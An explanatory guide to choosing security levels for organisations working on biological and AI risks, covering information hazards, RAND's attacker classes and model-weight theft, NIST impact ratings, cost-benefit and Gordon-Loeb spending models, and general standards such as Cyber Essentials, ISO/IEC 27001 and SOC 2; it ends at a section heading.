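# Choosing security levels for organisations that handle biological and AI risks

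## What these organisations hold and who might want it

A security level is a grade of protection. An organisation chooses one by asking what it holds, how much harm could follow if the wrong person got it, and how capable that person is likely to be. The answers vary widely among organisations that work on biological risks or the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some keep live pathogens or powerful AI models, while others keep little more than a mailing list.

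Seven kinds of organisation handle biological or AI risks. A pathogen laboratory grows, stores or studies organisms that cause disease. An AI developer trains large models. A data or tool holder keeps datasets on pathogens or runs AI tools for biology. A policy institute writes analysis for governments and the public. A model tester checks whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, often before its public release. A community organisation teaches, brings together or supports people who work on these risks, but does no research itself. A funder pays for such work and reads many confidential plans when deciding what to fund. These kinds overlap, since a university can run a laboratory, host a dataset and teach a summer course.

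### Basic terms

Something is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmithing course, for example, teaches skills that are as useful for burglary as for helping a locked-out neighbour. So much of biology and AI is dual use that the label alone is little help in deciding how much protection something needs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). In one of his examples, a burglar has a better chance of success if he knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home.

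Biosafety and laboratory biosecurity guard against different events. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Laboratory biosecurity aims to prevent theft, loss and deliberate misuse. A hospital that locks its sample freezer and counts the vials is practising it. A laboratory can do well at one and badly at the other. Biosafety levels grade only containment, so a high level is not evidence that a laboratory is hard to steal from.

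Information security means protecting information from loss and from unauthorised reading or alteration. Everyday examples include a second login code on an email account and a backup of family photographs.

### Four kinds of asset

The most obvious things these organisations hold are biological materials such as cultures, samples, toxins and genetic material. These are kept in a particular place, so walls and locks help protect them, and regular stock counts may reveal a theft. WHO's idea of biosecurity also covers equipment, methods, skills and data, so a list of biological materials alone is incomplete. WHO's risk assessment template covers the possible misuse of a laboratory's data, methods and results as well as its products.

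Bostrom distinguishes several forms of hazardous information. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for a capable reader to work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even from published material, because an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a document that picks out the most potent ones shortens the search. Policy institutes should be especially aware of attention hazards, since much of their work involves gathering public facts and ranking dangers. Defensive work also produces hazardous information. Zabel and Muehlhauser, writing as staff members of the funder Open Philanthropy, describe a researcher on medical countermeasures who writes down weaknesses in existing systems so that they can be fixed. An attacker could use the same notes to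 find those weaknesses.

AI models and biological data are another kind of asset. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, meaning its layout before training. The architecture is much less information than the weights and is harder to protect. Stealing a model is attractive largely because training one costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief would also escape any restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on customers. Citing press reports about models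 from Meta and Mistral, the study concludes that a leading model has leaked for good at least once, and perhaps twice.

Developers also hold know-how, including techniques that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier RAND work to these techniques. While weights can stay on a few guarded servers, a technique may fit into a few sentences and exist at once in code, in an internal document and in its inventor's head, so an attacker can copy the code, steal the document or get the inventor to reveal it. The technique's value depends on who obtains it. A thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply it to successive generations of models, while a thief without them can sell it to someone better equipped.

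Biological data should be considered alongside AI models because developers can train models on the data. The holder of a pathogen dataset therefore has to consider what a model trained on it might be able to do, as well as what a person might learn from reading it.

Every organisation holds ordinary sensitive records, such as applications, grant assessments, contact lists and travel plans. Laboratories do too, and MLO's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), a notice in the trade press, lists the handling of confidential information such as patient records among WHO's additions. These records can harm the people they describe, even though they don't help anyone make a weapon. Some of those people know things that could make them targets, which Bostrom calls the knowing-too-much hazard. A participant list with employers and specialities shows an attacker whom to approach. A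 travel plan shows when those people will be in a hotel or conference hall, where, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, physical security is weaker than in a controlled building.

### Theft and self-release

An organisation can lose control of an asset because someone takes it or because the organisation gives it out. Locks, passwords and vetting help stop people from taking assets, but they do nothing about a paper the organisation publishes, slides a speaker posts after a talk, or a model a developer offers for anyone to download. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

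In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish sort the dangers of sharing information by what gets out (an idea or the details of carrying it out) and who receives it (someone malicious or merely careless). Sharing can also cause harm through an intermediary. In one of their invented examples, a researcher tells a journalist about a disease so that pet owners can take care, and the journalist, wanting to give due credit, spreads the researcher's methods. Information that nobody can exploit when it is published may also become usable as technology improves, and by then nobody can take it back.

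Careless people deserve as much thought as malicious ones. Crawford and colleagues recount how a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand in 1997, after the government refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe farmers smuggled the disease in and released it on purpose. If so, the farmers wanted fewer rabbits and thought they knew better than the regulator.

Organisations can avoid releasing harmful information themselves by judging the risks before they share it. Crawford and colleagues observe that telling one key researcher sometimes achieves nearly all the benefit of publication with little of the risk. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes two methods for controlling the release of AI models. In a staged release, the developer releases components gradually, so that risks have time to appear before access widens. Under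 structured access, vetted researchers might receive the weights while the general public does not.

An organisation that treats everything as secret may lose useful criticism and protect very little. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who in 1972 mentioned her laboratory's plans for an experiment with a virus. Another scientist objected and pointed out dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through. Bostrom adds that a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea can persuade an adversary that the idea is worth having.

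An employee who talks too freely at a conference can reveal sensitive information without deciding to publish it and without anyone breaking in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count deliberately drawing out such talk as an attack, which they call elicitation. The experts at their workshop put human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, at the top of their concerns. Technical controls alone cannot deal with it. It helps to limit how many people know the sensitive information and to make sure those people know which information is sensitive.

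### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on the attacker's people, time and money.

| Class | People and skills | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
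| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; wholly untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
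| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
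| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, so one actor can appear in several. A criminal group that sends the same lure to thousands of strangers is running an OC2 operation at most, but if it spends months on a single victim, it moves up to OC3. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Almost any organisation would lose to a determined state, so it is more useful to ask whether a state would use one of its better operations on that organisation.

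RAND treats the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum and concedes that a single scale is a simplification, since attackers' money, skill, numbers and prior access can vary separately. The steps are also uneven, with the budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Each of RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, has the same number as the attacker class it should withstand.

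Money matters less for some attack methods than the table suggests. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company with commonplace security. For social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving access, their rough consensus was a 40 to 60 per cent chance for an amateur and more than 80 per cent for OC3 and above. These are rounded opinions from 2024, and RAND warned that social engineering could change very rapidly. That caution matters more now that attackers have AI to help them. At the later workshop of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 experts also judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's lapses, which are usually cheap to fix.

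### Insiders, and people who join in order to learn

An insider is someone with legitimate access who does harm, deliberately or not. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider may have no hacking skill, since someone like a senior researcher can already open the files. Permission to read files doesn't include permission to share them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class an insider's transfer to an outsider as unauthorised, whatever the insider's credentials. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, particularly what states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

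An attacker can create an insider by getting its own person hired, which RAND calls candidate placement. The experts gave this at most a 20 per cent chance for OC1 to OC3, 40 to 60 per cent for OC4 and more than 80 per cent for OC5, so they saw it chiefly as a method for states. But those figures are for jobs at a technology company. A course or a retreat may admit people on the basis of a short application form, which an attacker could get past without the help of an intelligence service. The newcomer would gain only the course materials, the conversation and a chance to get to know everyone else there.

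### The organisation as a route to others

That acquaintance is the main reason an organisation with nothing dangerous can still be a target. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, argue that advanced attackers are likely to hack companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), their suppliers, and anyone else who holds strategically relevant information. They base this forecast on attackers' motives, and it does not establish how often anyone attacks a charity or a funder for this purpose. Someone who controls a course organiser's email account can read who attends and where they work, then write to them under a name they trust about an event they attended. The recipient has far less reason to suspect such a message than one from a stranger.

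A funder's security matters especially because grantees find it hard to refuse a funder's requests. Zabel and Muehlhauser noticed this problem when looking for a security specialist to help Open Philanthropy's grantees. The specialist would learn the weak points of many organisations, and grantees might feel pressure to work with the new hire despite misgivings. Grantees would defer in the same way to an impostor writing from a funder's account.

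An organisation's exposure therefore depends on its contacts as well as on the dangerous things it owns. A state is unlikely to mount an OC4 operation against a reading group for what the group itself holds, but it might well devote a few days of one to the group's organiser if she writes every week to people at an AI developer.

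## Rating the harm and choosing how much protection to buy

Most organisations hold a few things that would interest a serious attacker, scattered among thousands of files that would not. Equal protection for everything either wastes money or leaves the dangerous few exposed. It is better to start from individual items and work in this order:

1. List the assets, including those that other people sent unasked.
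2. Rate the harm that would follow if each one leaked, if someone altered it, and if it disappeared.
3. Ask what a leak would add to what is already public.
4. Name the attacker who would want the item.
5. Ask whether the organisation needs to hold it at all.
6. Choose protection for whatever remains.

Spending comes last because the earlier steps often make it smaller.

### Listing and rating the assets

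The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, tells agencies in its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (2008) to rate the information a system receives as well as the information it generates. People tend to overlook received information, but it matters a great deal for funders and course organisers, who are sent many other people's ideas. They can prevent some of it from arriving. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a document for participants in an introductory course, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) invite people to contact them with worries about hazardous information but ask them to leave out the details, which can follow by a more secure route.

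An organisation can rate the harm using the three grades in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. US agencies must use them for most unclassified information. Charities don't have to, but the definitions are short and free.

| Rating | Effect on the organisation's work | Damage and financial loss | Harm to people |
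|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Main functions continue, noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Main functions continue, significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | One or more main functions stop | Major | Severe or catastrophic, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

A match in any one column is enough for the rating. A file whose theft could get someone killed rates high even if the organisation would carry on as before.

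Each item gets separate ratings for a leak, an alteration and a loss, because the harm from each can be very different. NIST calls the three properties being protected confidentiality, integrity and availability. A public web page has no confidentiality to lose, but a false statement planted on it could do real damage. In one example, NIST rates a power plant's sensor readings "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability.

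NIST suggests asking how an adversary could use the leaked or altered information to do harm directly, how a leak could help the adversary take control of something else, and whether the event would break a law. The second question is easy to overlook. A leaked list of passwords, for example, does no harm by itself but could give an adversary access to the systems they protect. NIST also warns that an intruder who can alter an agency's systems may use them to attack other systems.

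The rating depends on context as much as on content. In a working draft for a new edition of the guide, NIST (2024) describes three lists with identical fields, such as name, address and telephone number. The first list is of newsletter subscribers, the second of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third of undercover police officers. Ratings also change over time. A contract may be rated moderate for leaks while it runs and low once it is complete, so an asset register needs a date for the next review.

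The scale has a serious limitation for catastrophic risks because it stops at "high", so one death and a pandemic get the same grade. An organisation should therefore note beside each high-rated item roughly how many people the harm could reach and whether anyone could reverse it. The note should be brief. Himmel (2023), in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, advises scientists to work with a few scenarios in little detail, so that the assessment does not become a list of ways to misuse their work. The organisation should also protect the finished register accordingly, because a thief could use it to choose which files to take.

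### What a leak would add, and to whom

The harm from a leak depends on how much it adds to what is already available. Himmel has scientists check whether an item is already public, has circulated in a closed forum, is common in laboratories or is for sale. If so, protecting another copy achieves little. The details may still be worth protecting when the general fact is well known. For example, Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it safe to discuss the fact that some companies making DNA to order do not screen orders adequately, but would treat a list of those companies as hazardous.

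Information that will come out anyway can also do harm by coming out early. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate this with an example that they admit is contrived, in which a new weapon design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody leaks the design, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the world will face the threat for the last 20 of the 30 years. If it leaks today, the world will face the threat for all 30 years, which is 50 per cent longer. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution also grows by half, from 5 to 7.5 per cent of the original total.

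Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly conclude that the leak could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of catastrophe. Their example describes the design as 5 per cent of the risk, so the leak raises the total by 2.5 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 10.25 per cent. Their figure would be right if the design had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In general, the proportional rise is the threat's share of the total risk, multiplied by the years of exposure the leak adds and divided by the years of exposure without it, which here is 0.05 × 10 ÷ 20 = 0.025.

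The advice to be careful still holds after the correction. Raising the chance of an event that kills ten million people by a quarter of a percentage point adds 25,000 expected deaths, and few seminar discussions are worth that. The example's assumption that the extra ten years help only attackers is more doubtful, because defenders would have them too. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that biological weaknesses are often far harder to fix than software flaws. They add that the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines that can be adapted quickly, may be the same whether or not anyone knows about the particular threat. They do allow for telling a few people who could develop countermeasures.

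The harm from a leak also depends on who receives the item. Himmel asks how much modification and testing the item would need before a thief could use it, and which actors have the skill and resources to do that work. The actors who could use an item may not be the same as those who could steal it. A lone hacker might be able to steal an unfinished method but not use it, while a state could use it and would have many ways to get it. RAND's attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, provide a common vocabulary for specifying which attacker the protection has to stop.

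Himmel combines these judgements into a score. The scientist gives an item 0, 1 or 2 for each of four attributes: how accessible it is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm it could do, and how likely someone is to misuse it. A total of 0 to 2 means low misuse potential, 3 to 5 medium, and 6 to 8 high. Because the numbers are added, an item that could cause a catastrophe but scores zero on everything else totals 2, which is low, while an item that can do only minor harm but is easy to get, easy to misuse and attractive to criminals totals 6, which is high. Himmel then uses a grid that multiplies probability by severity, each on a scale of 1 to 5. This is an improvement, because a very unlikely catastrophe scores 5, or medium, but the grid still treats the worst possible harm as only five times as bad as negligible harm. Such scores are useful for sorting a long list, provided that someone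 looks separately at every item with the top harm rating.

### The high-water mark, and how to lower it

The ratings so far are for individual items, but an organisation buys most of its protection for whole systems, such as a shared drive or an email service. Under the high-water mark rule in FIPS 199, a system gets separate ratings for leaks, alteration and loss, each equal to the highest rating of any item on it. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then takes the highest of those three ratings as the level of the whole system. That level determines whether an agency must start from the low, moderate or high set of controls in NIST's catalogue.

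Take an invented funder with 20 staff and one shared drive:

| Item on the drive | If leaked | If altered | If lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the public website | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Newsletter subscribers | Low | Low | Low |
| Grant applications | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Draft received unasked, describing a gap in a country's defences against epidemics | High | Low | Low |
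| **Whole drive** | **High** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

Under FIPS 200, one document that the funder did not request makes the whole drive high-impact, including the newsletter. NIST adopted this rule because a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability usually leads to losses in the other two. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to read files can generally change and delete them as well. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the US government's most sensitive systems, declined to adopt the FIPS 200 version of the final step in its 2014 instruction, which lists its differences from NIST (CNSS 2014).

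Suppose the stricter controls would cost the funder $2,500 a year for each of its 20 staff, or $50,000 a year in total. It could instead move the draft to an encrypted, permanently offline laptop that only two people can open, for perhaps $4,000 a year, or delete the draft, which takes an afternoon. Either way, the highest rating left on the drive would be moderate. These prices are invented, but this kind of difference is typical, because the cost of raising everyone's security grows with the number of staff, while the cost of isolating one folder hardly changes.

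NIST recommends the same approach to private organisations that handle sensitive government information. In *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, Ross and Pillitteri (2024) explain that a contractor can put the equipment that handles this information in a separate security domain, using physical separation, firewalls or both. The strict requirements then apply only to that domain, so the contractor need not raise security elsewhere beyond what its own work needs.

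Isolation fails if people can still get at the draft or its contents some other way. Copies may remain in an email attachment, a backup or the downloads folder of whoever opened it first. If one administrator password opens both the laptop and the drive, the two are back at the same security level, because NIST requires password files to be protected as well as the most sensitive information on the system. The two readers may also discuss the draft in an ordinary chat channel.

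Deletion removes the problem more completely, but a law or contract may require the organisation to keep a record, or the organisation may hold the only copy of something useful. In this example, the funder can delete the draft, tell the sender it has done so and say it does not want another. When the research itself creates the hazard, the equivalent Himmel describes is to use a less dangerous organism or method, drop that part of the project or, as a last resort, cancel the whole project.

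### Testing whether a control is worth its cost

For the items that remain, an organisation can compare a control's cost with the harm it prevents. The control is worth buying if

fall in the yearly chance of a breach × harm from a breach > yearly cost of the control.

Suppose the chance of a breach of the funder's grant applications is 10 per cent a year, and a new control costing $60,000 a year would cut it to 4 per cent. A breach would cost the funder $200,000 in investigation, legal fees and lost time. It would also cost applicants and grantees $5 million, because the thief would know their plans and could write to them convincingly in the funder's name.

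| Whose losses count | Loss from a breach | Yearly saving (6% of the loss) | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's only | $200,000 | $12,000 | −$48,000 |
| Everyone's | $5.2 million | $312,000 | +$252,000 |

If the funder considers only its own losses, it should not buy the control. Even a perfect control, which removed the whole 10 per cent, would save it just $20,000 a year. The control is well worth its price when everyone's losses count, because outsiders bear 96 per cent of the loss. The same problem arises to some degree at any organisation whose contacts are more valuable targets than it is. A manager who makes a sound business case for security at such an organisation will buy too little. A donor could cover the $48,000 shortfall, or a contract or law could require the control.

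### The Gordon-Loeb model

With the cost test, an organisation judges one control at one price. Often, though, it must decide how much to spend, since a little more money buys a little more safety. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of this decision that researchers still use and extend.

The model needs three quantities. The chance of a breach with no extra spending is v, the loss from a breach is L, and the amount spent is z. A function S(z) gives the chance of a breach after spending z. Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls as spending rises, but by less and less with each dollar. The net benefit of spending z is the expected loss avoided minus the cost:

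(v − S(z)) × L − z.

The best level of spending is where the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the best level is zero.

For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL, where e is about 2.718. A simple member of one family shows where this number comes from. Suppose each dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−kz). Spending is best when the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss. This happens when kvL × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL) ÷ k. As a share of expected loss, this is ln(x) ÷ x, where x = kvL. The share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e. When x is below 1, the best spending is zero.

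If the funder's $60,000 control cuts the risk of a breach from 10 to 4 per cent, k in this formula is about 0.0000153 per dollar. If the funder counts only its own losses, its expected loss is $20,000 a year, x is about 0.3, and the best extra spending is zero. If it counts everyone's losses, the expected loss is $520,000 a year, x is about 7.9, and the best extra spending is about $136,000 a year, which would cut the risk to roughly 1.3 per cent. The $60,000 control is therefore worth buying, and on these assumptions the funder should buy more protection as well.

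That second calculation uses the model's extension to externalities, meaning harm that falls on others. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, includes a paper on how far private firms underinvest because of externalities. In the extended model, L is the loss to everyone. For the same families of S, the 37 per cent ceiling then applies to this larger loss, and the funder's ceiling rises from about $7,400 a year to about $191,000. A board that counts only its own losses would set the ceiling too low, in this case by a factor of about 26.

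The 1/e ceiling fails for some choices of S, as Jan Willemson showed with counterexamples published in 2006. One simple case is when spending can remove the risk entirely. Suppose the expected loss is $100,000 a year and a $90,000 programme would eliminate it, with each dollar removing an equal share of the risk. Each dollar spent prevents $1.11 of loss, so the organisation should spend the full $90,000, or 90 per cent of the expected loss. The ceiling depends on returns diminishing in particular ways, but many real controls are all-or-nothing, such as buying a separate laptop for the most dangerous folder. For these, the plain cost test is the better guide.

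The model also assumes that a year's spending has no effect after that year, but equipment and well-designed systems last longer. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) let security assets wear out gradually and also required them to earn a return on the money invested in them. They found that, on balance, protection costs less than the original model implies and the efficient amount is larger.

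### Decisions that survive poor estimates

These calculations need the probability of a breach, and hardly any organisation knows its own. Past experience is little help. A charity that has gone ten years without a breach could still have a yearly risk as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate it would have about a one in twenty chance of ten clean years. It may also have had a breach that nobody noticed. Expert opinion is not much more reliable, as the wide ranges in RAND's survey of attack methods suggest. Himmel calls the likelihood of misuse the hardest attribute to estimate, because it depends on someone else's intentions, and hopes mainly that trying to estimate it will make scientists think through some scenarios.

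It helps to ask what the probability would have to be for the decision to change. When everyone's losses are counted, the funder's $60,000 control pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 1.2 percentage points. The estimate was 6 points, so the funder should still buy the control even if that estimate is five times too high. If the 6 points are right, the control would still pay for itself if the loss to others were $800,000 instead of $5 million. The case against buying it on the funder's own savings alone is equally robust, because no control at that price could pay for itself that way unless the chance of a breach were at least 30 per cent a year. Deleting an unneeded file is worthwhile under almost any estimate, since it costs next to nothing.

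The model can give only a rough budget. If the chance of a breach is 5 per cent instead of 10, and spending is equally effective, the model's best figure for the funder drops from $136,000 to about $90,000. No one can tell those two probabilities apart from the evidence a small organisation has, so a spreadsheet result of $136,000 supports a budget somewhere around $100,000.

When the potential harm is catastrophic, the cost test can't be used to separate good purchases from bad ones. A $60,000 control against a $10 billion harm passes if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by six in a million. Nobody can distinguish six in a million from one in a million, so almost any proposed purchase would pass. For an item that could cause such harm, the organisation does better to ask first whether it can avoid holding the item, then which class of attacker would target it, and then which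 controls would stop that attacker at the lowest cost. If it cannot afford those controls, it should not keep the item.

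## General security standards and the minimum for every organisation

An organisation that has decided what to keep can use the general security standards that government agencies and industry bodies publish instead of inventing its own protections. These standards overlap a good deal because most attackers use the same few methods. They differ more in form than in content. A list of controls specifies protections, such as a second login step. A management system specifies how an organisation decides which protections it needs and keeps them in place. An audit report gives an outsider's opinion of one organisation's protections.

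### Lists of controls

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes the CIS Controls, a free list of 153 security measures now in version 8.1. CIS sorts them into three implementation groups (IGs) by an organisation's risk and resources. IG1 has 56 measures against the most common attacks, and every organisation should start there. IG2 adds 74 for organisations that employ people to manage their IT, and CIS warns that some of these need specialist skills to install. IG3 adds the last 23, for organisations that employ security experts and face sophisticated attacks. An organisation can check its own progress, so IG1 mainly takes staff time.

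Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is shorter and leads to a certificate. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, updates, user access and protection against malicious software. *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the current edition of the rules from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), requires an organisation to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days, remove accounts nobody needs, and use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, usually on top of a password) for every cloud service.

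For the basic certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a director or board member signs a declaration, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of devices. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, lists the basic fee in *The Benefits of Certification* as £320 for up to nine staff and £440 for 10 to 49, before tax. The security firm Cyphere found the £320 fee unchanged in September 2026. Cyber Essentials Plus costs more, and Forensic Control (2026), which sells it, charged at least £1,350 before tax in July.

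The scheme's designers wanted to stop attackers with modest capabilities. NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials* describes an attack from the internet with publicly known tools, which in RAND's terms means OC1 and the less ambitious end of OC2. The designers had investigated break-ins at several large organisations and judged that at least one of the five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Others suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to five, partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

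SP 800-171, Ross and Pillitteri's standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information, is much more demanding. Its third revision has 97 requirements. Some contain blanks, such as how soon a contractor must close a leaver's account, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. The standard protects confidentiality, so an organisation whose files would do most harm if altered or lost needs other controls as well. The text is free, but meeting the standard can easily cost a small organisation tens of thousands of dollars for equipment, specialists and written evidence. The government customer's contract determines whether the contractor may assess itself or must hire an assessor.

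A companion standard, SP 800-172, adds protection for information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets. NIST's May 2026 edition expanded the requirements on access, dividing networks into separate parts, and suppliers. Pillitteri and Ross (2026), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, do not expect agencies to select every requirement. The requirements are meant to counter an "advanced persistent threat", according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. The term usually means a skilled group, often working for a state, that keeps at one target for a long time. Such a group is roughly OC4, but meeting the requirements does not prove that an organisation could keep it out.

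### Management systems and audit reports

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for managing information security, and its current edition dates from 2022. An organisation has to define what its management system covers, assess its own risks, decide how to treat them, and review the results regularly. An annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An independent certification body checks the organisation's documents first and then its practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between. A small organisation can expect to pay thousands of pounds for the audits and spend a lot of staff time preparing. The standard doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, so an organisation that considers only petty criminals in its risk assessment may get the certificate even if its controls wouldn't stop more capable attackers.

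The NIST Cybersecurity Framework leaves even more to the organisation. NIST (2024) published version 2.0, which groups desired results under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation describes its current position and its target, then works on the gaps. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve the results, and says the framework is not a recommended checklist. The framework is free, has no official certificate, and is voluntary for most organisations outside the US federal government. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it does not specify which attackers to defend against. It is useful for explaining security to a board, but a charity with ten staff will get more from IG1, which sets out what to change.

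SOC 2 is an audit report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines an organisation's controls against criteria for security and, if the organisation chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures. Here too, the organisation decides which attackers its controls address, based on its own view of its risks. A first report, including preparation, can cost a small organisation tens of thousands of dollars, so it mainly makes sense for companies that sell online services. A charity is more likely to read a supplier's report than to commission its own, and can ask its email or file-storage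 supplier for a Type 2 report to see what failures the auditor found.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate may not cover the whole organisation, because NCSC allows an organisation to certify a separately managed part, provided that part includes staff devices and any cloud services it uses. According to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), applicants must now describe whatever they leave out, but the public sees only the description of what is in scope. A funder that relies on a grantee's certificate should therefore check that the certificate covers the whole organisation.

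Personal devices are a particular problem for organisations that run courses. Cyber Essentials covers the personal laptops that employees, volunteers and trustees use for work, but not those of students or outside contractors. NCSC still holds the organisation responsible for making sure that students' and contractors' devices are properly configured, but the organisation decides how, and no assessor checks. A course provider could therefore hold a valid certificate while a contractor edits its participant list on an infected home computer.

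The certificate also shows compliance only on the date of issue. IASME found that a small number of applicants for Cyber Essentials Plus, on learning that updates were missing, had installed them only on the devices the assessor was testing, and so passed with the rest of their computers still vulnerable. Since April 2026, an assessor who finds missing updates must retest the original devices and a new random sample, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate. The basic certificate involves no device testing, and only 1.1 per cent of applicants fail Cyber Essentials. Many applicants probably prepare well because the questions are public, but with so few failures, the certificate is a poor way to tell careful organisations from careless ones.

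NCSC's main evidence for the scheme is that organisations with the controls are 92 per cent less likely to claim on cyber insurance. NCSC acknowledges that the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. Organisations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) gives this some support, because certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, though Pye Tait suspected some overconfidence. If certified organisations would have claimed at a quarter of the usual rate anyway, the scheme would have cut their claims by 68 per cent, from 25 to 8 per cent of that rate.

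Pye Tait Consulting also cite a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99 per cent of vulnerabilities. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which controls work, explains why a similar figure from a 2019 study by the same lead researcher is weak evidence of protection against real attacks. The researchers in the 2019 study invented four companies and drew 200 known flaws at random. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 flaws that could have affected the companies. But the researchers assumed prompt updates, and real attackers prefer the roughly 5 per cent of flaws that are worth exploiting to a random selection.

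The review concludes that how well an organisation carries out a control matters more than whether it has the control. Certification is therefore most useful as a deadline for doing the work, and the certificate gives customers modest evidence that the organisation did it.

### The baseline controls and the evidence for them

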